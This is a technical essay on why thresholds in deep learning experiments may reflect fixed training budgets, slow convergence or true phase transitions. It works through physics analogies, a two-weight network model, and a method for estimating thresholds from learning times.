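# Slow Convergence and Phase Transitions in Deep Learning Experiments

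## Training runs, thresholds and phase transitions

Deep learning uses examples to train neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers. Researchers often find that a network has a skill only when some quantity exceeds a certain value, such as the amount of data, the size of the network or the variety of its training tasks. Many papers call this change a phase transition, a term physicists use for water freezing and for iron losing its magnetism when heated. The term implies a claim about where a network would end up if training went on indefinitely, but every real experiment stops training at some point. A threshold in the results can therefore come from the network, the stopping point, or both.

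Suppose an experimenter trains ten copies of a network for 50,000 steps each, the first on 1,000 examples of a task, the second on 2,000, and so on up to 10,000, and then tests them all. The copies with 6,000 examples or fewer do no better than guessing, while those with 7,000 or more answer almost everything correctly. A network with 6,000 examples may be unable to learn the task however long it trains, perhaps because the examples hold too little information. Or it may just need more training, and would succeed at step 80,000 or step 800,000. The test scores fit both explanations equally well, because every copy was tested after 50,000 steps.

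A network that has not learned by the end of a run may be unable to learn or may only need more time, and both can happen in the same system. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks that have to find hidden directions in their input data. The control parameter, meaning the quantity the experimenter varies, is the number of training examples per input dimension, and the theory puts the threshold for learning at about 6.0. At a value of 5, the network's correlation with the hidden directions stayed near zero throughout training, and if the theory holds, more time would not have helped. The network found the directions at around time 300, in the paper's units, when the value was 10, and at around time 100 when it was 15. Someone who stopped every run at time 200 would have recorded a failure at 10 and a success at 15, and would have placed the threshold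 somewhere between the two, well above 6, although the network at 10 only needed more time.

### The vocabulary of training

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples, and the goal of training is to find weights that make it small. Each training step of gradient descent finds the direction in which the loss falls fastest and moves all the weights a short distance that way. In practice, each step estimates this direction from a small random batch of examples, which makes the path noisy. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

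An epoch is one pass through the whole data set. If each step in the example above uses 100 examples, 50,000 steps amount to 5,000 epochs for the copy with 1,000 examples and 500 for the copy with 10,000. "Equal training" in that example means an equal number of steps. The training budget is the number of steps, or the amount of computation, after which researchers stop training and measure the results.

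A random seed determines the random parts of a run, mainly the starting weights and the order of the batches. Two runs that differ only in their seeds may learn the same skill at quite different times. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so weights stay large only if they keep reducing the loss. It is a form of regularization, which means pressure toward simpler solutions, and it can change both the solution a run reaches and how fast the run reaches it.

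Training accuracy is the share of correct answers on the examples a network learns from, and test accuracy is the share on examples held out from training. A network that memorizes its training set can reach 100% training accuracy while its test accuracy is no better than chance. Sometimes test accuracy rises long after training accuracy has reached its maximum, a delay researchers call grokking.

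A plateau is a stretch of training during which the loss or accuracy hardly moves. From the curve alone, it looks like the end of learning, but the model can still be changing a good deal while accuracy is flat. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes tasks related to parity (deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones) on which SGD gathers many weak correlations with the right answer before accuracy visibly improves. An experimenter looking at a plateau usually does not know the run's convergence time, which is the time it needs to come close to its long-run state.

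### Two plots with one name

Papers use the term "phase transition" for two kinds of plot. A training curve shows one run's performance against training time. A threshold plot shows final performance against a control parameter, and each point comes from a separate run.

Hong and Hong (2025) base the claim in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* on the training curve. They trained a language model with 3.6 million weights on a collection of Shakespeare's text, one character at a time, and tracked the length and correctness of the words it produced. These statistics changed abruptly at one point early in training, although the loss curves showed nothing unusual there. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026) counts the transitions within a training run for image classifiers. It defines a transition as a change from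 one epoch to the next in how well the network's internal representations separate the classes.

Threshold plots were used earlier in the study of learning curves, which show performance against the number of training examples. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) reviews cases in which the curve changes almost discontinuously at some sample size. It also questions some of these cases, because theorists sometimes find the abrupt change in a mathematical bound on the error, and the error itself may not change abruptly. A threshold plot with model size on the horizontal axis is the usual evidence for emergent abilities, which are skills that researchers report in larger language models but not in smaller ones.

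*Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) mixes the two usages. It starts from the physicist's notion of an abrupt change in a large system of interacting parts, then treats the training epoch as one control parameter alongside the temperature setting for text generation and a number in the prompt. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) distinguish the two usages in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. They call a sudden drop in the loss during one run a dynamical transition, and say that the formal status of such events "has remained elusive". A Bayesian transition, which has a mathematical definition, is a jump in the posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the data, as the number of examples grows. Chen and colleagues suspect that a Bayesian transition underlies each dynamical one, but they offer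 this as a hypothesis to test.

A very small calculation shows why a sudden drop in a training curve does not establish a transition. Let a be the strength of a skill, from 0 to 1, and let it reinforce itself while it is weak:

da/dt = k·a·(1 − a)

With k = 0.01 per step and a starting value of one millionth, a stays below 0.1 for about 1,160 steps and then climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 in about 440. A loss that depends on a will show a long plateau and then a steep fall. If the starting value is one trillionth instead, the plateau lasts more than twice as long but the climb still takes about 440 steps, so the fall looks even sharper on a plot of the whole run. The equation has one variable, which ends at 1 from every positive starting value, so the steep fall does not mark a change in the long-run state.

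Earlier theoretical work derived how long a simplified transformer (the type of network behind current language models) takes to form a certain circuit. The circuit forms in two stages, one with a duration proportional to the input length and the other with a duration proportional to its square. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) point out that such timescales cannot distinguish a true phase transition from a steep but smooth change, because both would have the same timescales.

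### The physicist's definition

In physics, a phase transition is a point at which the long-run state of a system changes with a singularity (a jump, a kink or an infinite slope) as a control parameter varies. The singularity exists only in the limit of infinite system size. The order parameter is the measured quantity used to distinguish the phases, and it is near zero in one phase and clearly nonzero in the other.

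*More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) explains the definition with the Ising model, a simplified magnet. Each site of a lattice carries a spin that points up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins have lower energy when they agree, and an outside magnetic field favours one direction. The temperature and the field are the control parameters. The order parameter is the magnetization, the average of all the spins.

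Only an infinite magnet can have a singularity in its free energy at a finite, nonzero temperature. A magnet with N spins has 2^N possible configurations, and each occurs with a probability proportional to e^(−H/T), where H is its energy and T the temperature. The sum of these terms determines all the magnet's equilibrium properties. When N is finite, the sum is positive and smooth, so its logarithm, which gives the free energy, is also smooth. This smoothness can fail when the sum has infinitely many terms.

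The change in magnetization gets closer to a jump as the number of spins grows. In the simplest case, the coupling between spins is so strong that all N of them always point the same way. The magnetization is then tanh(Nh), where h is the strength of the field relative to the temperature, and it rises from −0.76 to +0.76 as h goes from −1/N to 1/N. The rise is gradual with ten spins. With as many spins as there are atoms in a nail, it is still smooth but too steep for any instrument to distinguish from a jump. Physicists took some time to agree on this. According to an account that Kadanoff quotes, the chairman of a 1937 meeting held a vote on whether the sum over configurations could explain a sharp transition.

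By this standard, no neural network or kettle of water has ever undergone a phase transition. Kadanoff accepts this and treats phases as an extrapolation from the behaviour of large bodies. Experiments can test whether a change keeps getting steeper as the system grows. For a network, the counterpart of the number of spins might be the number of neurons in a layer, the dimension of the input or the length of the input sequences, and anyone claiming a transition has to specify which. Zhao similarly regards talk of phase transitions as only qualitative until someone specifies an order parameter and a scaling limit.

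A phase transition in the physicist's sense should sharpen as the system grows, and some published claims don't fit this definition well. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) reports a transition early in training in the pattern of correlations between neurons, citing growing fluctuations and a large connected cluster as evidence, but it also finds that the transition gradually diminishes in larger models. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) is more cautious and writes of "phase-transition-like phenomena". It says that whether there is a sharp transition from a network whose internal features barely move to one that learns new features depends on the model.

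### Jumps, continuous transitions and crossovers

In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps. When water boils at a fixed pressure, for example, its density falls by a factor of more than a thousand. The two phases coexist at the transition, and the system absorbs or releases a finite amount of heat as one turns into the other. *Subsystem Symmetries and Fracton Models in Quantum Error Correction* (Canossa, 2026) describes how a system may stay disordered below the transition temperature when cooled, and ordered above it when heated. Because of this dependence on history, called hysteresis, the temperature at which an observer sees the change is not, in general, the transition temperature.

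In a continuous, or second-order, transition, the order parameter grows from zero without a jump. Iron behaves this way when it cools through its critical temperature without an external magnetic field. As the transition approaches, spins influence one another over longer distances and fluctuations grow. There is no phase coexistence or hysteresis.

A method due to the physicist Lev Landau, which Lavie and colleagues apply to neural networks, puts both types in one picture. Let m be the order parameter, and let the probability of each value be proportional to e^(−Λ·S(m)), where Λ grows with the size of the system. In a large system, m then sits almost surely at the lowest point of S. Take

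S(m) = (r/2)·m² + (u/4)·m⁴, with u positive.

For positive r, S is lowest at m = 0. For negative r, it is lowest at two points, m = ±√(−r/u), which move gradually out from zero as r falls, so the transition at r = 0 is continuous. Near the transition, S is nearly flat around its lowest point, and the typical squared fluctuation of m, roughly 1/(Λr) for positive r, becomes large.

The flat valley also slows convergence. If m moves downhill, as weights do in gradient descent, it decays as e^(−rt) near the bottom. The convergence time is 1/r, which is 100 steps at r = 0.01 and 10,000 at r = 0.0001. It grows without limit as r approaches 0, which physicists call critical slowing down. At r = 0, the decay follows 1/√(2ut), so the elapsed time must quadruple for m to halve. *The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold* (2026) derives the same inverse-square-root law for gradient descent near a degenerate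 point of a loss function and offers it as one mechanism for plateaus. The paper restricts the claim to a simplified local model and does not extend it to SGD in practical networks. On the other side of the transition, where r is negative, a small m grows at a rate of |r|, so the ordered state takes longest to appear just past the transition.

A first-order transition needs a landscape with competing valleys, for example

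S(m) = (r/2)·m² − (1/4)·m⁴ + (1/6)·m⁶.

When r is large, the only valley is at m = 0. As r falls to 0.25, a new valley appears on each side of zero, though both are shallower than the old one. All three are equally deep at r = 0.1875, and below that value the new valleys are deeper. The transition is at 0.1875, where the lowest point switches, but the valley at zero persists until r reaches 0. Between 0.1875 and 0, a system that starts at m = 0 and only moves downhill stays there in a metastable state, which means that a lower state exists but the system must cross a barrier to reach it. An experimenter who lowers r slowly in a system with little noise would see the jump near 0, and would see the system jump back near 0.25 when raising r again.

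The switch is sharper in larger systems. If two valleys differ in depth by 0.01, the shallower one has about 37% of the deeper one's weight when Λ is 100, and about 0.005% when Λ is 1,000.

A steep change may be a crossover rather than a phase transition, meaning that it stays smooth however large the system becomes. Ising's one-dimensional magnet, a chain of spins, has no phase transition at any temperature above absolute zero, even with infinitely many spins. But when the coupling between neighbours is three times the temperature, the slope of the magnetization at zero field is e⁶, or about 400. If measured on a coarse grid of field values, the magnetization would appear to jump.

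Lavie and colleagues find all three behaviours in one small network. They train a single attention layer, the component that sets how much weight a transformer gives each part of its input, to copy the previous symbol in a sequence. The control parameter is the number of training sequences. With standard softmax attention, in which the weights always sum to one, the loss drops discontinuously at about 300 sequences, which is a first-order transition. With linear attention, which lacks that normalization, the layer starts averaging over its whole input at a much smaller number of sequences, in a continuous transition. It then shifts from averaging to copying as the number of sequences grows by several hundred. This shift visibly reduces the loss, but in the theory it is a crossover, because a second continuous transition would need another symmetry to break, and the layer has already broken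 the symmetry between its two mirror-image solutions.

Their theory describes the attention pattern that the data and prior assumptions make most probable, whether or not training would find it. To test it, they trained several networks at each data size and reported only the runs that reached the lowest point of the landscape. With softmax attention, every run reached it. With linear attention, some runs could have stopped at a higher local minimum, and including them might have shifted where the change appears in the plot. Theory and experiment agree closely, but for linear attention they agree about the best long-run state, which a single run with a fixed budget may not reach.

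### Bifurcations

A long-run state can change suddenly even in a finite system. A dynamical system is a rule for how a state changes over time, and a bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of its long-run states as a control parameter varies. The landscapes above contain several bifurcations, each involving a single variable. In the first landscape, the state m = 0 loses its stability at r = 0. In the second, a valley and the ridge bordering it appear together at r = 0.25 in a saddle-node bifurcation.

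This is consistent with the argument about finite sums, which applies to a system whose fluctuations carry it through all its configurations, so that its averages include every valley. Gradient descent without noise follows one path to one end point, and that end point can switch abruptly in a network of any size, though noise from random batches smooths the switch.

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a saddle-node bifurcation controlled by the strength of regularization. Above a critical strength, the solution that has learned a feature of the data disappears. Well below that strength, the learned solution is better, but a network at zero stays trapped there until noise carries it over the barrier. The average wait is longer when the barrier is higher.

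Bifurcations can also occur inside the network during training. A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself, so that activity is a dynamical system with the weights as its control parameters. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) finds that abrupt drops in the loss of such networks coincide with the appearance of new resting states in their activity. A sudden drop in a training curve can therefore mark a real qualitative change, even without a large-size limit. Showing this required analyzing the activity, because the drop in loss alone is not enough evidence.

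### Five explanations of a threshold

When an experiment reports that a skill appears only above some value of a control parameter, at least five explanations are open.

1. There is a true transition: the long-run state itself changes at the threshold, and the change grows steeper without limit as the system grows.
2. Convergence is slow: the runs below the threshold are on their way to the same solution as the runs above it, and the training budget ends before they arrive.
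3. The runs below the threshold are stuck in a metastable state, although a better solution exists on the far side of a barrier.
4. Two solutions are in a race, such as memorizing the examples and finding the general rule, and the control parameter decides which one the network learns first.
5. The threshold comes from the measurement, because a pass-or-fail metric or an average over seeds gives the plotted curve a shape that the underlying skill does not have.

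More than one of these can hold at once. In the experiments on hidden directions, the theory predicts a true transition at 6 examples per dimension, and convergence is slow just above it. Longer training would lower the observed threshold toward 6 but, if the theory is right, not below it. Similarly, if the copy with 6,000 examples, one of the ten described at the start of this section, succeeded after 500,000 steps, the experimenter could drop the claim that 6,000 examples are too few but would still not know whether 3,000 are.

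## How a fixed training budget produces a threshold

A network with two weights can show both a false threshold, which comes from the training budget, and a true one. The network multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b, so its output is abx. The correct output is sx, where s is the strength of the single feature the network has to learn. An exact formula gives the network's state at every moment of training, so we can compare what an experimenter would record after any budget with the long-run state.

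Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived the formula in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* while studying linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, with many inputs and outputs. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights line up with the data, such a network splits into features that do not interact, and each feature behaves like a network with two weights. A feature is a pattern in the inputs that goes together with a pattern in the outputs, and s measures how strongly the two are linked. In this model a true threshold exists only with weight decay, which Saxe and colleagues did not use but later work added.

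### The long-run state

The loss is the squared error plus a penalty on large weights, with λ as the strength of the weight decay:

L = ½(s − ab)² + (λ/2)(a² + b²)

For gradient descent with small steps, this gives

da/dt = b(s − ab) − λa

db/dt = a(s − ab) − λb

Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. At a learning rate of 0.01, a time of 100 means 10,000 steps.

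The learned strength is u = ab, and the product rule gives du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u) − 2λu. If the two weights are equal, a² + b² is 2u, and the equation becomes

du/dt = 2u(s − λ − u).

Equal weights are a reasonable assumption. Weight decay shrinks the difference a² − b² in proportion to e^(−2λt), and *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) proves a similar result for whole weight matrices. Without weight decay, the difference stays constant, so it remains small if both weights start small.

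The learned strength u stops changing at u = 0 and at u = s − λ. When s is at or below λ, the right-hand side is negative for every positive u, so u decays to zero. When s is above λ, u rises when it is below s − λ and falls when it is above, so it converges to s − λ from any positive starting value. Zero is still a fixed point in this case, but it is unstable, so the network stays there only if it starts at exactly zero.

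With both weights equal to m, the loss is ½m⁴ − (s − λ)m² plus a constant. This is the Landau form for a continuous transition, with u as the order parameter. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, call the change a second-order phase transition. It is also a bifurcation, since it happens in a network of fixed size. For three features with strengths 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3, they find that the network gains the features one at a time as the weight decay falls, strongest first, each when λ equals its strength. The calculation assumes training without noise and, in effect, unlimited data. With three or more layers of weights, the same penalty creates barriers between solutions.

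The threshold exists because the network multiplies its weights. Under the same penalty, a network with a single weight w ends at w = s/(1 + λ), which is positive for every positive s, because at w = 0 the error pulls the weight upward with force s and the weight decay exerts no force. With two weights, the pull on each is proportional to the other, so near zero the pull and the decay are similarly weak, and the decay can be stronger.

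Kobayashi and colleagues confirmed the prediction by training two 5-by-5 matrices on features with strengths from 0.2 to 1. As they raised λ, each learned strength fell in a straight line and then vanished. They measured the strengths after 1,000 steps, so their results also reflect a fixed training budget. Transformer attention layers also contain products of weight matrices, and models such as GPT-3 and LLaMA 2 are trained with a reported weight decay of 0.1. In Kobayashi and colleagues' experiments on language and vision models, weight decay substantially reduced the number of independent directions in these products.

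### The time course of learning

Let r = s − λ be the distance above the threshold. The equation is then du/dt = 2u(r − u), and it has a simple solution because the logarithm of u/(r − u) rises at the constant rate 2r. From a starting value u₀,

u(t) = r / (1 + (r/u₀ − 1)·e^(−2rt)).

For a small u₀ and a positive r, the curve is S-shaped. It stays near zero for a long time, climbs steeply and levels off at r. Setting u = r/2 gives the half-learning time:

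t½ = (1/2r)·ln(r/u₀ − 1)

When u₀ is one millionth, the half-learning time is about 58 for r = 0.1, 461 for r = 0.01 and 3,453 for r = 0.001. A feature ten times closer to the threshold takes about eight times as long. The factor would be ten if the logarithm stayed constant, but the logarithm shrinks because a weaker feature has a lower final strength to reach.

Saxe and colleagues also found that learning time is inversely proportional to s, apart from a logarithmic factor. They compared their formula with simulations that started at a strength of one millionth and used 32 input patterns whose properties came from a branching tree. The formula matched a linear network with random starting weights reasonably well. It also matched a network with a nonlinear hidden layer, though they cautioned that this match probably depends on the task.

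### From learning times to thresholds

Suppose an experimenter trains many copies of the network without weight decay, each on a feature of different strength s, and stops them all at t = 100. The learned strength u is then about 0.003 for s = 0.04, 0.015 for s = 0.05, 0.044 for s = 0.06 and 0.066 for s = 0.07. On a plot, the network seems to acquire the skill around s = 0.055. In the long run, however, u equals s for every feature, and the plot would be a straight line through the origin with no threshold.

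This false threshold looks more abrupt than the true one, where the learned strength rises from zero at a steady slope. The false threshold is steeper because the solution contains an exponential. A small change in s changes the growth rate, and the difference compounds over 100 units of time.

A fixed training budget can have a similar effect to weight decay, since both leave the network with only its stronger features. Ladewig and colleagues compare early stopping to regularization in this way. But the learned strengths differ. At t = 100 without weight decay, a feature with s = 0.1 has reached almost exactly 0.1. With a weight decay of 0.055 and unlimited training, it would settle at 0.045. An experimenter who records only whether each feature is present would miss this difference.

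### Where a moving threshold ends

Here, a feature counts as learned if u has reached half of its long-run value when training stops. The apparent threshold is then the value of s at which the half-learning time equals the training budget. The table gives this threshold for a network without weight decay and for one with λ = 0.5, both starting from one millionth.

| Training budget (t) | Apparent threshold in s, λ = 0 | Apparent threshold in s, λ = 0.5 |
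|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.055 | 0.555 |
| 1,000 | 0.0042 | 0.5042 |
| 10,000 | 0.00028 | 0.50028 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.5 |

Without weight decay, the network eventually learns every feature, so the apparent threshold falls toward zero as the training budget grows. With λ = 0.5, the threshold approaches 0.5, and no amount of training is enough to learn features below that value. The two columns differ by exactly 0.5 in every row, so each tenfold increase in the budget lowers both thresholds by the same amount.

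The network has a true threshold, even though extending training from 100 to 1,000 lowers the measured one from 0.555 to 0.504. The shorter run put the threshold in the wrong place, but the shift does not make it an artifact of short training. Some drift is unavoidable at a true transition of this kind, because the half-learning time grows without limit as r approaches zero. Whatever the budget, some features lie so close to the threshold that the network has not learned them yet, and it learns some of these with a larger budget.

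The same thing happens outside neural networks. Martin, Tang and Chialvo (2025), in *Finite-time scaling on low-dimensional map bifurcations*, studied the logistic map, a rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with μx(1 − x). For μ between 1 and 3 the sequence settles on a single value, and just above 3 it alternates between two. This bifurcation is provably at μ = 3, but when Martin and colleagues stopped the sequence after a finite number of repetitions, from about a thousand to about 260,000, the point of greatest sensitivity to μ differed from 3 by an amount inversely proportional to the number of repetitions.

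The evidence is the limit that the threshold approaches as the budget grows. Estimating it takes several budgets and an assumption about how the threshold approaches it. If the distance from the limit shrinks in inverse proportion to the budget, the thresholds at budgets of 100 and 1,000 give estimated limits of −0.0014 without weight decay and 0.4986 with it. Both estimates are close to the true limits but slightly too low, because over this range the distance shrinks by a factor of 13, rather than 10, when the budget increases tenfold.

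A threshold that stops moving is not conclusive either, because it may only reflect the cutoff used to measure learning. Suppose the experimenter counts a feature as learned only if u exceeds 0.01. Without weight decay, the apparent threshold is then about 0.047 at a budget of 100 and 0.010 at a budget of 1,000, and it stays at 0.010 however long training continues. A network that has perfectly learned a feature of strength 0.005 still fails this test. The half-value criterion also means little when r is only a few times larger than u₀, because the network then starts close to the target value.

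### Decay at the threshold and away from it

When s equals λ exactly, r is zero and the equation reduces to du/dt = −2u². Its solution is

u(t) = u₀/(1 + 2u₀t),

which at long times is close to 1/(2t), whatever the starting value. This is a power law, so halving u takes twice as much training each time. When r is not zero, the remaining distance to the long-run state eventually shrinks as e^(−2|r|t), and each halving takes the same amount of time. The convergence time is 1/(2|r|). This is critical slowing down again, and experimenters can look for it directly by measuring convergence times.

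The difference is large in practice. In a network that already has the feature at strength 0.5, raising the weight decay λ to 0.01 above s reduces the learned strength to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ after a time of 1,000. Raising λ only to s leaves the strength at about 0.0005 after the same time. An experimenter with a sensitive instrument would still detect the feature at the threshold, and even slightly below it, and would therefore place the threshold too low. When the network starts near zero and has to learn the feature, the experimenter would place the threshold too high.

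A small starting value can hide the power law altogether. *Scaling invariance* (2026) describes a plateau at bifurcations of this type, followed by power-law decay, with the time of the changeover depending on the starting value. In the two-weight network, the changeover comes at about t = 1/(2u₀), which is 500,000 when u₀ is one millionth. Until then u hardly moves, so the run looks like one that is about to learn.

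Corral (2024), in *Universal finite-time scaling*, derives the shape of the whole curve at long but finite times. For this network it is

u = (1/2t)·G(2rt), with G(z) = z·e^z/(e^z − 1).

G is a smooth function, so at any finite time the plot of u against s has a rounded bend, about 1/t wide, where the long-run state has a sharp corner. The corner exists only in the limit of infinite time, just as the jump in a magnet exists only in the limit of infinitely many spins. *Finite-time scaling in local bifurcations* (2018) introduced this parallel, in which time (here, training time) corresponds to system size. The formula does not contain the starting value u₀, so it holds only when t is much larger than 1/(2u₀). The budgets in the table are far too short for the formula to hold when u₀ is one millionth, so those thresholds do not follow a simple inverse law.

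Power-law decay is not enough to identify a transition, because slow learning can have other causes. In *Universal scaling laws in the gradient descent training of neural networks*, Velikanov and Yarotsky (2021) analyzed very wide networks in which the error is a sum of many independent parts. Each part decays exponentially, but the rates extend down towards zero, and under their assumptions the sum falls as a power of time. For a standard network that has to learn the outline of a region in d dimensions, the loss falls as t^(−1/(d+1)), so in four dimensions, halving the loss takes 32 times as much training. This happens without any control parameter being at a special value, whereas the two-weight network has power-law decay only at r = 0 and exponential decay on either side.

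### Small initial weights and long plateaus

While u is small, it grows exponentially, so each tenfold reduction in u₀ adds about 1.15/r to the half-learning time, or 115 for r = 0.01. Smaller initial weights therefore lengthen the plateau but not the climb, as in the earlier example of a skill that reinforces itself.

The starting weights also move the apparent threshold. With a training budget of 1,000, the threshold appears at r = 0.0042 when the weights start at one millionth and at r = 0.0116 when they start at one trillionth. The long-run state is the same in both cases. Two laboratories using the same network, data and number of steps could therefore report thresholds that differ by almost a factor of three because they chose different starting weights.

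Depth makes the effect much stronger. For a linear network with three layers of weights and no weight decay, the equation of Saxe and colleagues becomes du/dt = 3u^(4/3)(s − u). The relative growth rate now falls as u shrinks, so growth from a small value is slower than exponential. If every weight starts at 0.001 and s = 1, two layers take a time of about 7 to reach half strength, while three layers take about 1,000. Saxe and colleagues therefore conclude that large initial strengths are crucial for fast learning in deep networks.

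### The order of limits

The starting value is often smaller in larger networks, which complicates any statement about the long run. A random direction in d dimensions has an average squared overlap of 1/d with any given direction. As a simple model of network size, suppose that the two-weight equation describes a feature hidden in d dimensions and that u₀ = 1/d. The half-learning time is then about ln(rd)/(2r). For r = 0.1, it is 58 when d is a million and 127 when d is a trillion.

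When the size d and the training time both grow without limit, the result depends on which limit is taken first. If the time grows first, with d fixed, u approaches r for every feature with positive r, so the network learns every feature above s = λ. If d grows first, with the training budget fixed, the starting value goes to zero before u has time to grow, so u approaches zero for every feature and the network learns nothing. Letting the time grow afterwards doesn't change this, because a network that starts at exactly zero stays there.

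The training budget can also grow with size. If it is 10·ln d, then in the limit of large d the network learns the features with r above 0.05 and none of those below. The learned strength jumps at this threshold, more sharply as d increases, which looks like a first-order phase transition. The threshold's position depends entirely on the factor of 10 in the budget, and a factor of 20 would move it to 0.025. A threshold that sharpens with size can therefore come from the budget if the budget changes with size, so a proper test has to vary the two separately.

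How fast the escape time grows with size depends on the network and the task. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) examines a small nonlinear network that must break the symmetry between its two neurons before it can learn. In simulations averaged over five seeds, the escape time grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the dimension, while the descent that followed took almost the same time in every dimension. Both results match the pattern of the two-weight model. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) also finds exponential growth from small random overlaps and a final descent much shorter than the plateau. Extra neurons help there mainly by raising the chance that one starts well aligned, since the best-aligned neuron determines how quickly the network escapes the plateau.

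For other tasks, the amount of training needed grows faster with the size of the problem. In *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra* (2024), a student network learns to imitate a teacher network, and for fixed data and learning rate the escape time grows as the square of the number of hidden neurons in the teacher. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) cites a result that, when every training example is new, the number of examples needed to leave the starting region grows as a power of the dimension. The power depends on the task. For some tasks it is two, so ten times as many dimensions require about a hundred times as many examples.

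Theorists often let the size grow first because the mathematics is easier. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* uses this order to obtain its threshold of about 6.0 examples per dimension. Some of the hidden directions are "hard", meaning that the correct output gives no information about the average input along them. For example, if the output is the square of a hidden quantity, it reveals the size of that quantity but not its sign. The paper proves that in the limit of infinite dimension, no fixed number of training steps is enough to learn a hard direction. Taken literally, this would mean that the network never learns one, however many examples it has.

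The paper gets around this by studying the shape of the loss around the network after a fixed number of steps. Above a critical number of examples per dimension, the loss curves downward along a direction that points partly towards the hidden directions, and the network can then escape over a time of order log d. The predicted threshold is the value this critical number approaches as the number of steps grows, after the dimension has gone to infinity. The paper proves its results on the shape of the loss, but it supports the link to actual learning at times of order log d with a heuristic argument and with simulations, which agree well with the prediction.

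Two limits commute if taking them in either order gives the same answer, and mathematicians have to prove this case by case. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) proves it for the width and depth limits of these networks when they are trained with a version of gradient descent that caps the size of the gradient. The result applies to any fixed number of training steps, so it does not settle whether either limit commutes with the limit of infinite training time.

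### Which limit a claim needs

To show that a model of a given size cannot learn a skill from a given amount of data, an experimenter has to take the limit of long training with the size held fixed, and only then compare sizes. A theorem about infinitely large networks after a fixed number of steps cannot show this, because a finite network may only need somewhat longer training. In practice, if the experimenter can estimate the convergence time, training for several times that long can replace the infinite limit.

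Forecasting what a particular model will do after a planned training run doesn't involve taking a limit, so the apparent threshold at the planned budget is the right one to use. A claim about what happens as model size and training budget grow together is incomplete without a rule for how the budget depends on the size.

Waiting forever at a fixed size can also give a correct but useless answer. A finite magnet below its critical temperature, with no outside field, will eventually reverse its direction by chance, so its magnetization averaged over infinite time is zero. Physicists still call it magnetized, because the wait grows so quickly with size that nobody will ever see an ordinary magnet reverse on its own. Similarly, it makes sense to train a network for longer if the time it needs to learn grows as the logarithm of its size. If that time grows exponentially, it is fair to say that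 the network "cannot learn", because no experimenter will see it do so.

Even with the limits specified, the threshold applies to only one way of initializing and training the network. In the experiments on squared outputs, computing the initial weights from the data instead of choosing them randomly lowered the threshold about fivefold. An efficient algorithm designed for the task can begin to find the hidden direction with as few as 0.5 examples per dimension, a twelfth of what the randomly initialized network needs.

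## Locating a threshold from the time learning takes

Critical slowing down makes measured thresholds inaccurate, but experimenters can also use it to find the true threshold. If the learning time grows without limit at the threshold, they can estimate the threshold from how the learning time grows among successful runs, without training a network right at it.

### The method

The method has four steps.

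1. Choose a mark that counts as having learned, such as a loss of 0.01 or half of a skill's long-run strength.
2. Train networks at several values of the control parameter x on the side where learning succeeds, with several seeds at each value, and record the time τ at which each run reaches the mark.
3. Fit a power law, τ = A·(x − x_c)^(−θ). Here x_c is the threshold, θ sets how steeply the time grows, and A is a constant. If θ is 1, then 1/τ is a straight line in x, and the threshold is where the line reaches zero.
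4. Repeat the fit without the points farthest from the threshold and check whether x_c stays where it was.

The two-weight network from the previous section is a good test because its threshold is known exactly. With a weight decay of 0.5 and a starting value of one millionth, its half-learning time is 57.6 for a feature of strength 0.6 and 108.2 for a feature of strength 0.55. A straight line through the two values of 1/τ reaches zero at a strength of 0.493, close to the true threshold of 0.5. The apparent threshold at a training budget of 108 is 0.55, and lowering it to 0.507 would take a budget of about 630.

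Without weight decay, features of strength 0.1 and 0.05 take the same two times to learn, and the line reaches zero at a strength of −0.007. The method therefore distinguishes the network with a threshold from the one without. The small error arises because the half-learning time contains a logarithm, which makes 1/τ slightly curved as a function of strength. The error is larger when the runs are farther from the threshold. For example, strengths of 0.7 and 0.6 give an estimate of 0.487.

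### A worked example with a predicted threshold

*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, by Montanari and Wang, reports learning times near its predicted threshold of about 6.0 examples per dimension. In its main example, the correct output is z², where z is the input's component along one hidden direction. The learner is a single neuron with a smooth activation function (GeLU), trained from random weights by gradient descent on the whole training set. A run succeeds if the correlation between the weights and the hidden direction exceeds 0.5.

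Early in training, the neuron partly overfits its examples and the gradient becomes small. It can escape only if the loss curves downward along a direction that points partly towards the hidden direction. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes this curvature. Each eigenvalue is the curvature along one direction and is negative if the loss curves downward there. Most eigenvalues form a continuous band, but with enough examples, one negative eigenvalue separates from the band, and its direction is correlated with the hidden one.

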